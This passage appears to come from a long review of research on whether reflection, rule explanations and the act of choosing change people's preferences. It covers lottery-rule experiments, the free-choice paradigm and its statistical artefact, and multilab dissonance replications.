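| Rule the person had accepted | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Changed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| A third option should not matter | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
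| Its opposite | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% |
| Independence (online study) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite (online study) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The percentages are shares of conflicts, not of people, and some people had many more conflicts than others. The few remaining conflicts in each row ended in some other combination of changes.

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it after seeing that it breaks a rule they accept. By that definition, nearly half of the violations were mistaken choices. In another 13%, participants gave up the rule instead, so accepting it counts as the mistake. Adjusting rules and choices until they fit resembles what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, but these participants did it on only a single screen.

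The 37% of conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some participants may have decided that the rule was good but had exceptions. Others probably got tired of resolving conflicts. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time, although this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of following a rule, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to resolve. In that version, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

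Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a less direct method. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, then showed them where their answers were inconsistent and let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the students were shown the inconsistency but never explicitly told the rule behind it. Benjamin and colleagues found that, on average, the reconsidered choices agreed better with almost all of the standard rules. However, because the choices were hypothetical, the students could give the answer that seemed to be expected without losing any money.

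### Correction or compliance

When an experimenter tells a participant that her choice breaks a rule, she may change the choice because she now sees that it was wrong, or because she doesn't want to look foolish.

Nielsen and Rehbeck took several precautions against this. People could be paid according to either their original or their revised choices, so changing a choice for show could cost them money. The instructions said there were no right or wrong answers, and the screen did not favour changing the choice over dropping the rule. The choice also conflicted with a rule the person had accepted herself, so being shown the conflict should feel less like a correction from an authority.

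The most useful precaution was to include an opposite for every rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Hardly anyone would want to follow such a rule on reflection, so people who change their choices to fit it are presumably confused or trying to oblige. Participants accepted these opposite rules only about 10% of the time. When an opposite rule conflicted with their choices, they changed the choice 20% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary rules. That difference is evidence that the ordinary rules have some real appeal.

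But Bayle and colleagues found in their reanalysis that the results behind this average differed between rules. People changed 78% of their choices to fit the rule that a third option should not matter, and 14% to fit its opposite. Under the independence rule, anyone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should also prefer a coin toss between A and some third lottery to a coin toss between B and that third lottery. In an online study with 500 people, participants changed 31% of their choices to fit independence and 31% to fit its opposite, so these revisions give no sign that people were correcting mistakes.

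In the online study, participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions with tempting wrong answers, were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule (36% and 17%). Those who scored above average did both about equally often (27% and 30%). If changing the choice were a sign of insight, we would expect the higher scorers to favor it more. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use a rule to settle decisions they find hard. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the most troublesome, and switched them all. Someone who was nearly indifferent may be happy to follow any reasonable rule without having discovered that she preferred the other lottery all along.

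Bayle and colleagues repeated the experiment online with a larger sample, using the rule about third options. 51% of the participants accepted the opposite of this rule, which suggests that many were not paying close attention. Those who had accepted and broken the ordinary rule changed on average 21% of the choices that broke it to fit the rule, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is probably real, but most people did not correct most of their supposed mistakes.

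Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original design was biased in favour of the rules. An ordinary rule may look better beside an absurd one, and the only people who got a chance to revise were those who had accepted a rule and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues dropped the opposite rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and had 237 students in Bonn review all their relevant choices, including those that broke no rule. They also picked lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. In one example, a random number decides which column applies:

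| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for Lottery 2, so anyone who cares only about the prizes and their odds should take Lottery 1. The rule that favors Lottery 1 is called stochastic dominance. But if the last column comes up, a person who took Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. With Lottery 2, the most she can miss out on is €21. Someone who hates regret might take Lottery 2 and keep that choice after seeing the rule.

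Herweg and colleagues looked at each student's choices before and after the review for each of four rules. In 59% of cases, the student never broke the rule. Another 25% were violations with a clear interpretation. About 70% of these were intentional, meaning that the student kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. The rest were mistakes that the student corrected while accepting the rule. Mistakes were about as common as intentional violations only for stochastic dominance.

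These figures don't directly contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because they include students who had never accepted the rule and so had nothing to correct when they kept breaking it. The new design may also be biased, since it displayed the lotteries in a way that draws attention to regret. Together, the two experiments suggest that people's reconsidered choices, like their original ones, depend on how the experimenter presents the options.

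Compliance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Herweg and colleagues also review studies in which people revisited earlier choices without anyone explaining a rule to them, and their choices still tended to become more consistent with standard theory. People also do not accept every rule an experimenter recommends. According to Bayle and colleagues, Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it, and Humphrey and Kruse recently found the same in much larger studies.

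### When reflection corrects a choice

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training or reflection makes people's judgments less dependent on irrelevant details in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). Philosophers and other academics judged versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others, and considered a choice between a safe and a risky response to a deadly disease. The philosophers' answers depended on the order of the trolley cases and on whether the disease problem was worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. These effects were no smaller than among the other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case did not reduce the effects, which were also no smaller among philosophers who specialised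 in these issues or said they already had a stable opinion.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people who know a lot about politics don't change their attitudes when they analyse their reasons for them. Their beliefs may mostly favour one side, whereas a philosopher who has studied the trolley problem knows good arguments on both. The order of the cases may then affect which arguments she finds more convincing. If so, expertise keeps a preference stable only when most of what the expert knows favours it.

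Expertise doesn't seem to make distraction more useful either. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) combined the evidence on medical decisions by experienced and novice clinicians and found that unconscious thought did not significantly improve accuracy.

The philosophers also had a harder job than the participants in the lottery experiments, because Nielsen and Rehbeck showed those participants the conflict on screen and explained it. An order effect only becomes visible when researchers compare people who read the cases in different orders, so a philosopher can't detect it by examining her own answers, however carefully.

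Even people who accept a rule often don't correct choices that break it if the rule is hard to apply. Stochastic dominance was the most popular of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six rules, accepted by 90% of participants, yet when people broke it they changed the choice only 29% of the time and left the conflict alone 49% of the time. Transitivity is easier to follow, and people changed 66% of the choices that broke it. The lotteries matter too. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the transitivity tests, one option was clearly better than another, so people who broke the rule had probably made a mistake. In the Bonn experiment, where the lotteries gave people a reason to be intransitive, intentional violations of transitivity were significantly more common than mistakes.

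So reconsidering is most likely to correct a choice when someone can see which rule she broke and had no good reason for breaking it. Telling her to think longer does not show her the rule, and in the car and apartment experiments most people seem to have decided within about half a minute anyway. Asking her to weigh more attributes may make her answers less stable, unless she already has a settled view of how much each one matters.

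## Whether choosing an option makes people like it more

Psychologists have also asked whether making a choice changes preferences even without the added thinking of writing reasons, weighing attributes or checking the choice against a rule. In choice-induced preference change, someone who picks one of two things she likes about equally ends up liking it more and the other less. This is hard to demonstrate because people also tend to pick what they already liked more, and for about fifty years the standard experiment could not separate that tendency from the effect of choosing.

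### Brehm's experiment

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) described the first experiment of this kind, with 225 women studying psychology at the University of Minnesota. Each woman thought she was doing market research and would receive a product as payment. She inspected eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, and rated each one's desirability on a scale from 1 to 8.

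The experimenter then let her choose between two of the products. He pretended that the pair was random, but he had picked one that she had rated at about 5, 6 or 7 and another that she had rated either half a point to a point and a half lower or two to three points lower. Once she had chosen, he boxed the product and put it with her belongings. She read short reports on four of the products and then rated all eight again without seeing them. The experimenter later explained that the women could not keep the products, and only two or three seemed to resent it.

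Psychologists now call this design the free-choice paradigm. They measure its result by the spreading of alternatives, which is the rise in the chosen item's rating plus the fall in the rejected item's rating:

spread = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) + (*R*₁ − *R*₂),

where *C* and *R* are the ratings of the chosen and rejected items, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the first and second round.

Some of the women chose between two closely rated products and then read reports about other products. They rated the chosen product 0.20 points higher than before and the rejected one 0.66 points lower, so the gap between the two widened by 0.86 points. When one product had started well ahead of the other, the gap widened by 0.47 points. Brehm also gave some women a product without letting them choose. Their ratings of it fell by 0.40 points, as he expected, because high ratings tend to drift back towards the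 average. Merely owning a product therefore did not seem to make people like it more. The results fitted a new theory by Brehm's adviser, Leon Festinger, that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of an option they reject and relieve the discomfort by changing their view of the options.

These figures leave out about a third of the women. Brehm excluded 30 who chose between similar products, such as the toaster and the sandwich grill. Their ratings of the two products moved closer together by about half a point on average. He also excluded 48 who chose the product they had rated lower. The second exclusion seemed harmless because these women, if anything, also shifted their ratings in favour of their choice.

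### How ratings can spread without a change in liking

Dozens of free-choice experiments followed. Critics raised many objections to other experiments inspired by Festinger's theory, but according to *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018), nobody made a mathematical objection to any of this work until 2010. That year, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that ratings would spread in Brehm's design even if choosing had no effect on anyone.

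Ratings are never exact, so suppose that a student rates two posters 5 each, although her true liking is 5.5 for one and 4.5 for the other. She then picks the poster she truly likes better. If her second ratings are right on average, she will on average rate the chosen poster 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. The first rises by half a point and the second falls by half a point, so the expected spread is 1.0 even though her liking for the posters has not changed.

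People don't always pick the option they like better. If she does so 80% of the time, the expected spread is

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 0.6.

More generally, if the true values differ by *g* and she picks the better poster with probability *q*, the expected spread is (2*q* − 1) × *g*. It is zero only if she likes the posters equally or her choice is no better than a coin toss.

Brehm's exclusions mattered for the same reason. If a woman rates the toaster above the lamp and then picks the lamp, her choice is some evidence that her first ratings were wrong. Brehm excluded the women who did this, so the remaining choosers' first ratings were more likely to be right, and their second ratings should agree better with their first. The women who received a gift had no chance to reveal such errors, and Brehm kept all of them. His correction for drifting ratings does not solve this problem, because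 he estimated the drift from products that nobody had chosen or rejected.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, checked the argument by simulating the experiment. Their simulated participants had fixed preferences for 80 items, with random noise in both their ratings and their choices. Over 10,000 runs, the ratings of chosen and rejected items still moved apart, and they moved further apart after hard choices than after easy ones. Researchers had taken this pattern as support for Festinger's theory, since a hard choice should cause more discomfort. In the simulation, it appears because a hard choice gives more information about what the person already prefers. When two items have the same rating, the choice is the only sign of which one the person prefers, but when one is rated much higher, an observer can already guess.

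Chen and Risen had also claimed to prove that this artefact is always positive. In 2015, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof was wrong. Their counterexample uses items with different first ratings, which a small change to the poster example can illustrate. Suppose the true values are still 5.5 and 4.5, but the student first rates the posters 6 and 4, exaggerating the difference instead of hiding it. If she always picks the better one, its rating should fall to 5.5 while the other rises to 4.5, giving a spread of −1.0.

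Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is flawed but conclude that decades of consistently positive results are still informative. However, they also prove that the artefact is positive when the first ratings are equal, and experimenters usually offer people items with equal or similar ratings. The old results may still contain a real effect, but they don't show how large it is.

### Asking for the choice last

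Chen and Risen measured the artefact by changing the order of the tasks. Some people ranked a set of art prints, chose between two of them and ranked the set again (rate-choose-rate). Others ranked the prints twice before making the same choice (rate-rate-choose). The second group's choice reveals just as much about their preferences, but it came after both rankings, so it can't have affected either one. Any extra spread between the chosen and rejected prints in the first group is therefore evidence that choosing had an effect.

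The participants, all University of Chicago students, ranked 15 postcard-sized prints. The critical choice was between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th. The table gives the average spread in rank positions, with approximate 95% confidence intervals for the difference.

| Experiment | Rate-choose-rate | Rate-rate-choose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (80 people) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 (−0.89 to 1.79) |
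| Second (100 people) | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 (−0.05 to 2.05) |

People in the rate-rate-choose groups rated the prints further apart the second time, before they were offered the choice. The usual standard compares this spread with zero, so both groups would have counted as showing choice-induced preference change.

The first experiment may have been a weak test of whether choosing has an effect, because each person made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the chosen prints, which gave them little reason to dwell on any particular choice. In the second experiment, Chen and Risen told people that they would get the print they picked, and the difference between the groups was larger (*p* = 0.06). With 40 or 50 people in each group, neither experiment could reliably detect a modest effect. The experiments show that the artefact is substantial, but they are weak evidence that choosing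 has no effect.

The control could also be too strict. If someone's liking really shifts between the two rankings, a choice made after the second ranking might reflect that shift, and the control group's spread would include some real change. But in the first experiment, people's choices contradicted their second ranking about equally often in the two groups (13% and 10%), so this probably had little effect there.

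### Choices that reveal nothing

Another remedy is to make the choice uninformative. In the poster example, a student who chooses by tossing a coin has an expected spread of zero. So if people choose blindly and their ratings still spread, the spread can't be due to their choices revealing what they liked.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate from 1 to 6 how happy they would be to spend a holiday in each of 80 places. The researchers then told participants that pairs of place names would flash up too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to press a button for the place they preferred in each pair. The screen actually flashed a string of meaningless symbols. After each button press, it showed two place names and marked one as the person's choice.

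When people rated the places again, their ratings of the "chosen" ones had risen by at most about a tenth of a point (*p* < 0.03). Their ratings of the rejected ones had not changed, but the two changes did not differ significantly. Ratings also did not change significantly in two other groups, for whom a computer openly made the choices. This suggests that ratings rise only if people believe they chose for themselves. However, the cover story gave people some reason to treat a button press as a clue to what they liked, so the experiment doesn't show that ratings would also rise after a choice people knew was random.

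A later study with a similar design, *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, found no significant change in how 44 people rated pictures of landscapes. This shows that the effect Sharot and colleagues reported is not easy to reproduce, but it is only weak evidence against an effect that small.

Researchers can also influence which item people choose without deceiving them. In a 2012 experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues took two items with the same rating and paired one with something better and the other with something worse. People usually rejected the first item and chose the second, though they never compared the two directly. The ratings then moved apart. The main analysis excluded cases where people did not choose as expected, which reintroduces some of the artefact. But the ratings also moved apart in an analysis that kept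 every case, and Izuma and Murayama accept this as evidence of a real effect.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used a similar idea in a much larger preregistered experiment with real money. One bet paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. In the first stage, people chose between this bet and a randomly assigned version that was either obviously worse or obviously better, such as one with the same prizes but a 27% or 37% chance of the larger one. Almost everyone who wants more money will choose the original bet over the worse version and reject it for the better one, whatever their attitude to risk. In the second stage, they chose between the original bet and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise.

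Each person saw eight such sets, and the researchers paid out on one of their sixteen choices. Of the 718 people with usable data, 132 picked an obviously worse bet at least once, and the researchers excluded them as planned. Among the other 586, those who had earlier chosen the original bets picked them in 6.05 of the eight second-stage choices on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had earlier rejected them.

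In four of the eight second-stage choices, the decision was easy and 86% to 98% of people picked the original bet, so an earlier choice had little room to raise that share. In the four harder ones, people picked it 60% of the time if they had earlier chosen it and 58% if they had rejected it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic estimate the overall effect at 0.4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7, which makes an effect of more than about 4 points unlikely.

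This is good evidence that picking something does not automatically make people more likely to pick it again, but weaker evidence about the kind of choice Brehm studied. Nobody gives up anything by turning down an obviously worse bet, so there is no discomfort to relieve. People also have less room to reinterpret a bet with stated prizes and odds than a holiday in Greece. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge the first limit and say that nobody has yet found a good way to test choices between economic options that each have some advantage.

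### Infants and monkeys

Children too young to rate items can still choose between them. Chen and Risen discuss a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom, who gave four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys a choice between two items, A and B, that they seemed to like equally. Those who picked A then chose between B and a third item, C. The researchers expected them to pick B half of the time if rejecting it had not affected how much they liked it. The children picked B only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when they had received A without choosing it.

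But the 37% should be compared with a third, not half. Three items can be ranked in six ways. If a child who picks A over B really likes A more, only three rankings remain: ABC, ACB and CAB. C is ahead of B in two of them, so a child whose preferences never change should pick B about a third of the time, which is close to 37%. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* makes a similar objection to this kind of evidence and reports an experiment in which participants compared the items explicitly and showed no sign that choosing had changed their preferences.

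Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) answered with an experiment in which the children chose blindly and the monkeys only seemed to have a choice. Both still avoided the item they had "rejected". According to Izuma and Murayama, this design solved the original problem but created others. The children's second choice was blind too, so it could not show what they liked. Egan and colleagues tested each monkey's preference with ten further choices, any of which might have changed it.

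The best-known study of infants, *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, describes seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. In the basic procedure, a baby picked one of two toys to play with, and the researchers then offered her the toy she had left behind and a new one (Medical Xpress, 2020). Babies reliably chose the new toy. This preference disappeared when the researchers had picked the first toy for them, so the babies weren't simply attracted to novelty. The researchers conclude that choosing shapes preferences even in people with little experience of making decisions.

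The comparison with toys picked by the researchers does not remove the artefact, because a baby who picks one toy may already like the other less, while being handed a toy reveals nothing about a baby's preferences. The researchers argue that existing attitudes to the toys do not explain their results, but a blind choice is a more direct test. Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age*, used blind choices and found the effect in toddlers but not in infants. An earlier report of this preregistered work, *2-year-old children, but not 1-year-olds, show blind choice-induced preferences*, covers 200 children aged 16 to 36 months. The two-year-olds avoided an object they had discarded without seeing it, but the one-year-olds did not. The evidence for the effect is therefore more convincing in toddlers than in infants.

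### How large the effect is

Researchers usually express the effect as Cohen's *d*, which here is the extra spread due to choosing divided by the standard deviation of the spread. Izuma and Murayama combined the four suitable results available in 2013 and got a *d* of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of experiments, most of which did not control for the artefact, gave a *d* of 0.61.

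The most thorough estimate comes from Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all designed to exclude the artefact, and found a *d* of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49). Several methods of analysis supported a real effect, and they found no evidence that unpublished negative results explained it.

In the second Chicago experiment, the extra spread was one rank and the standard deviation was about 2.6 ranks, so *d* was about 0.38. An effect of average size would therefore move two prints apart by about one place in a ranking of 15, for example by moving the chosen print up half a place and the rejected one down half a place.

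For ratings, suppose the gap between a student's scores for two posters varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A *d* of 0.40 then adds 0.6 points to the gap in favour of the poster she chose. If her ratings follow a bell curve, her chances of rating the chosen poster above the other are as follows.

| How much more she really likes the rejected poster | Without the effect of choosing | With it |
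|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 66% |
| 1 point | 25% | 39% |
| 2 points | 9% | 18% |

An effect of this size can often decide which of two equally liked options is rated higher afterward, but it rarely reverses a clear preference. The standard deviation of 1.5 points is only an illustration, and people whose ratings vary less would shift by fewer points.

A *d* of 0.40 may still be too high. The 43 studies averaged about 51 participants, and statistical checks for missing studies can fail to detect them. Many small experiments also supported the predicted advantage of unconscious thought before a large replication failed to find it. No replication of comparable size seems to have tested the free-choice paradigm with ordinary goods and a proper control for the artefact. The lottery experiment comes closest, and an effect as large as the one in the table would probably have shown up in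 its harder choices.

The average also combines results from different remedies, some of which may not remove the artefact completely. Even so, the true effect is probably not zero, because blind choices and the rate-rate-choose control have both produced some evidence of an effect, and the two methods have different weaknesses.

### How long it lasts

In most free-choice experiments, people give their second ratings within minutes. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) is the main exception. Students rated holiday destinations, chose between pairs of them and rated them again. When the researchers contacted them 2.5 to 3 years later, the students still rated the places they had picked over equally rated alternatives higher than they had at the start.

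Only 18 of the original 39 participants returned, and just nine of those had made their own choices in the first session. The other nine had watched a computer choose, and they made their own choices at the end, three years later, as a rate-rate-choose control. Izuma and Murayama point out that choices made so much later may be more or less noisy, which would change the size of the artefact. They also note that the paper reports a significant difference between the two groups for the immediate ratings but not for the later ones.

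Persistence is weak evidence that choosing changed the students' preferences, because the artefact doesn't fade. If a student already preferred Greece to Thailand but her first ratings didn't show it, her later ratings should move towards that preference whether she gives them after five minutes or three years. When students had chosen between places they first rated differently, their ratings of the chosen places had fallen three years later and their ratings of the rejected places had risen. This looks like the negative artefact that Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe. Sharot and colleagues had not predicted the result and advise caution about it.

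Other studies suggest the change can be short-lived. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a 2012 paper on preferences for smells, reviews two older experiments. In one, chosen and rejected books stayed apart in people's ratings for at least 30 minutes after the choice. In the other, job ratings shifted in favour of the rejected job after 4 minutes, shifted in favour of the chosen one after 15, and were back to normal after 90. Neither experiment controlled for the artefact. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study in Singapore in which researchers secretly swapped some of the faces people had chosen, found no differences in attractiveness ratings two weeks later.

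How long the change lasts may also depend on people's experience with what they chose. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Vroom and Deci in which the chosen option lost some of its inflated rating once people had experienced it, while the rejected option stayed devalued. This is plausible because someone who hangs up a poster soon learns how much she likes looking at it, but learns nothing more about the one she rejected.

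## How values shift before and after a decision

Free-choice experiments collect no ratings during the choice, so they can't show when a change in liking happened. It may happen while people are still deciding, or afterward, perhaps because they want to feel that they chose well or treat the choice as a clue to what they like. Without knowing the timing, we can't tell whether a student took a poster because she had grown to like it more or adjusted her liking to fit her decision.

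### Explanations that start after the choice

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts bear on each other but conflict, as when a smoker knows that smoking is unhealthy. He expressed the amount of dissonance as

*D* / (*D* + *C*),

where *D* counts the thoughts that conflict with whatever is hardest to change, and *C* counts the thoughts that fit it, each weighted by importance. Once a student has taken the cat poster, the choice is hard to undo. Everything good about the Monet then adds to *D*, and everything good about the cat adds to *C*. She can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the Monet was rather dull or that the cat is funnier than she thought.

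Daryl Bem, who ran the study in which students misremembered their old opinions, proposed self-perception theory in 1967. In this theory, people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, and discomfort plays no role. The student sees that she took the cat and concludes that she must like it.

Under both theories, her ratings should not change until she has chosen. Both also allow a change after a blind choice, as long as she believes the choice was hers.

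### Arguing for higher tuition fees

Much of the evidence for dissonance comes from a different kind of experiment, called induced compliance, in which people argue for something they oppose. People who felt free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for making them argue against their own view, so the theory predicts that they will change their opinions more than people who were simply told to do it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people in each group and reported a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

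Thirty-nine labs in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. Most labs told the students that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the rise after the experimenter reminded them that doing so was up to them. A second group was instructed to argue for it. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies the university should look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write, then rated their agreement with the rise from 1 to 9. The main analysis included 3,822 students after exclusions.

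| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Agreement afterwards (1–9) | Change since an earlier survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the rise, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the rise, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Being free to refuse made no significant difference to students' agreement with the rise (−0.03 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). But arguing for the rise increased agreement by 0.26 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.34) among students who did so freely, compared with those who wrote about other policies. That is about half a point on the nine-point scale, and most students still opposed the rise.

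The conflict that students reported fits Festinger's original idea, which was about inconsistency rather than freedom. But among the students who had freely argued for the rise, those who felt more conflicted agreed with it less. Differences in conflict also did not explain the gap between the groups. This evidence is hard to interpret because students who had already relieved their discomfort by changing their attitude might have reported less conflict.

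Self-perception theory also fits these results poorly. It predicts that the students who were told to write would change less, because an essay written on instruction reveals little about the writer's opinions. A simpler explanation is that students persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, which they would do whether or not they felt they had a choice. This would resemble the poster experiment, where women adopted the attitude implied by the reasons they managed to write down.

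In this experiment, "choice" meant being free to refuse a task. Participants didn't choose between two things, so the result can't show whether picking a poster makes people like it more. It does weaken the case that dissonance explains such a change, because researchers had long treated freedom of choice as essential to the dissonance effect.

According to Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected to the replication because students who were told to write their essays still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt responsible for their essays too. Sleegers and colleagues, who had worked on the replication, answer that nine earlier studies found even higher ratings in the equivalent group, and researchers had read them all as supporting the theory.

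In the other reply, *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) regrouped the students by how free they said they had felt. Among those who argued for the fee rise, only students who reported high freedom moved towards their essay's position. But as Sleegers and colleagues point out, students who hated the idea of higher fees may have felt less free while writing and also been harder to persuade. The random assignment is better evidence. It raised felt freedom by about two points without changing attitudes, which would be surprising if feeling free were what changed people's minds.

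Sleegers and colleagues tested only one type of experiment, so they don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory. But their survey of 104 earlier studies of this type found serious weaknesses in the evidence. The studies averaged about 17 people per condition, when detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes about 86, and none was preregistered. A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, takes the debate beyond the laboratory by drawing on research into military conscription and fraternity hazing.

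### Ratings that drift towards the leading option

Suppose someone is choosing between a flat with a balcony and a flat with a short commute. As she begins to lean towards the balcony, it starts to seem more desirable and the short commute less important, which makes her lean further. Eventually the flat with the balcony looks clearly better, although she has learned nothing new about either flat.

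In experiments published in 2004, Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak found that people's ratings of attributes shifted in favour of the option they were leaning towards before they announced a decision. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, review this work and related studies by Edward Russo and others, in which mock jurors, doctors and shoppers interpreted new information in favour of the option already ahead. The shifts may not last. In one later study they faded within 15 minutes when people did other tasks in the meantime, and in another they had diminished after about ten days.

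Many of these experiments asked people which way they were leaning before asking for new ratings. Stating a leaning is already a small choice, so dissonance or self-perception could also explain the changes in ratings.

### Sharpening uncertain values

A coherence shift distorts the evidence to suit the leader. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, propose that ratings can also spread before a choice without any such distortion. Their account has four steps:

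1. People have only a rough idea of how much they like each option.
2. When two options seem about equally good, and especially when these impressions are vague, people aren't confident enough to choose.
3. They put in effort to think about the options again, and may notice things they had overlooked. Their estimates become more precise and often move.
4. Once they are confident enough, they choose. Their later ratings keep some of what they worked out.

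A simple formula shows how this could work. If a person's estimates of two options are *a* and *b*, with uncertainties (standard deviations) *s*ₐ and *s*_b, the probability that the first is really better is

Φ((*a* − *b*) / √(*s*ₐ² + *s*_b²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Suppose that a student values one poster at 5.2 and another at 5.0, with an uncertainty of 1 point each. She can be only 56% confident that the first is better. After looking again, she values them at 5.8 and 4.8, with an uncertainty of 0.6 each. Her confidence is now 88%, so she takes the first poster, and its rating has already moved 0.8 points further ahead.

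The second look could equally have favoured the other poster. She would then have chosen that one, and the ratings would again have spread in favour of her choice. So the average spread is positive even if her thinking is unbiased. This resembles the statistical artefact in Brehm's design, except that here deliberating really has changed her estimates.

In the formula, confidence also depends on how certain she is about each option's value. If her initial uncertainty had been only 0.2 points for each option, the same small gap would have made her 76% confident, and she would have had less reason to think again.

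Lee and Daunizeau tested the account with 123 people and pictures of 108 sweet snacks. People rated how much they liked each snack and how sure they were of that rating. They also chose between pairs of snacks and rated their confidence in each choice. As in Chen and Risen's experiments, a control group chose last. The average spread was 5.0 points in the main group and 2.6 in the control group, which suggests that choosing had a real effect but doesn't show when that effect occurred.

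To separate the explanations, the researchers looked at which choices were followed by the two snacks' ratings moving furthest apart. They argue that if dissonance causes this change, it should be largest for someone who is sure the two snacks are equally good, and for someone who doubts her choice. If value refinement causes it, the change should be largest for someone who is unsure how good the snacks are, and for someone who is confident in her choice.

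| | Spread if dissonance causes it | Spread if refinement causes it | What happened in the main group | Stronger than in the control group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings further apart | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Yes (*p* = 0.004) |
| More certain of first ratings | Larger | Smaller | Smaller | Not significantly (*p* = 0.10) |
| More confident in the choice | Smaller | Larger | Larger | Barely (*p* = 0.049) |

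The results in the main group fit refinement on every row, but the last column makes them much weaker evidence for it. Ordinary rating errors could produce the same patterns, because people who are unsure probably give noisier ratings, and people are more confident when their real preference for one snack over the other is much stronger than their first ratings showed. The relationship between confidence and spread was about three-quarters as strong in the control group, where choosing could not have affected either rating. The dissonance column is also open to dispute, because Lee and Daunizeau derived its predictions themselves and, as far as they know, nobody had stated them before.

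Response times didn't settle the matter either. If people change their estimates by thinking longer, slower choices should have a larger spread, but they had a slightly smaller one (a correlation of −0.12). Lee and Daunizeau suggest that people may think harder rather than longer. They also simulated a decision-maker who gradually lowers the confidence she requires as time passes. When thinking fails to separate the options, she takes a long time and eventually makes a choice she is unsure of, with little spread. If the required confidence stays fixed, response time and spread should have no systematic relationship. Because the theory can accommodate either result, the observed correlation gives it little support.

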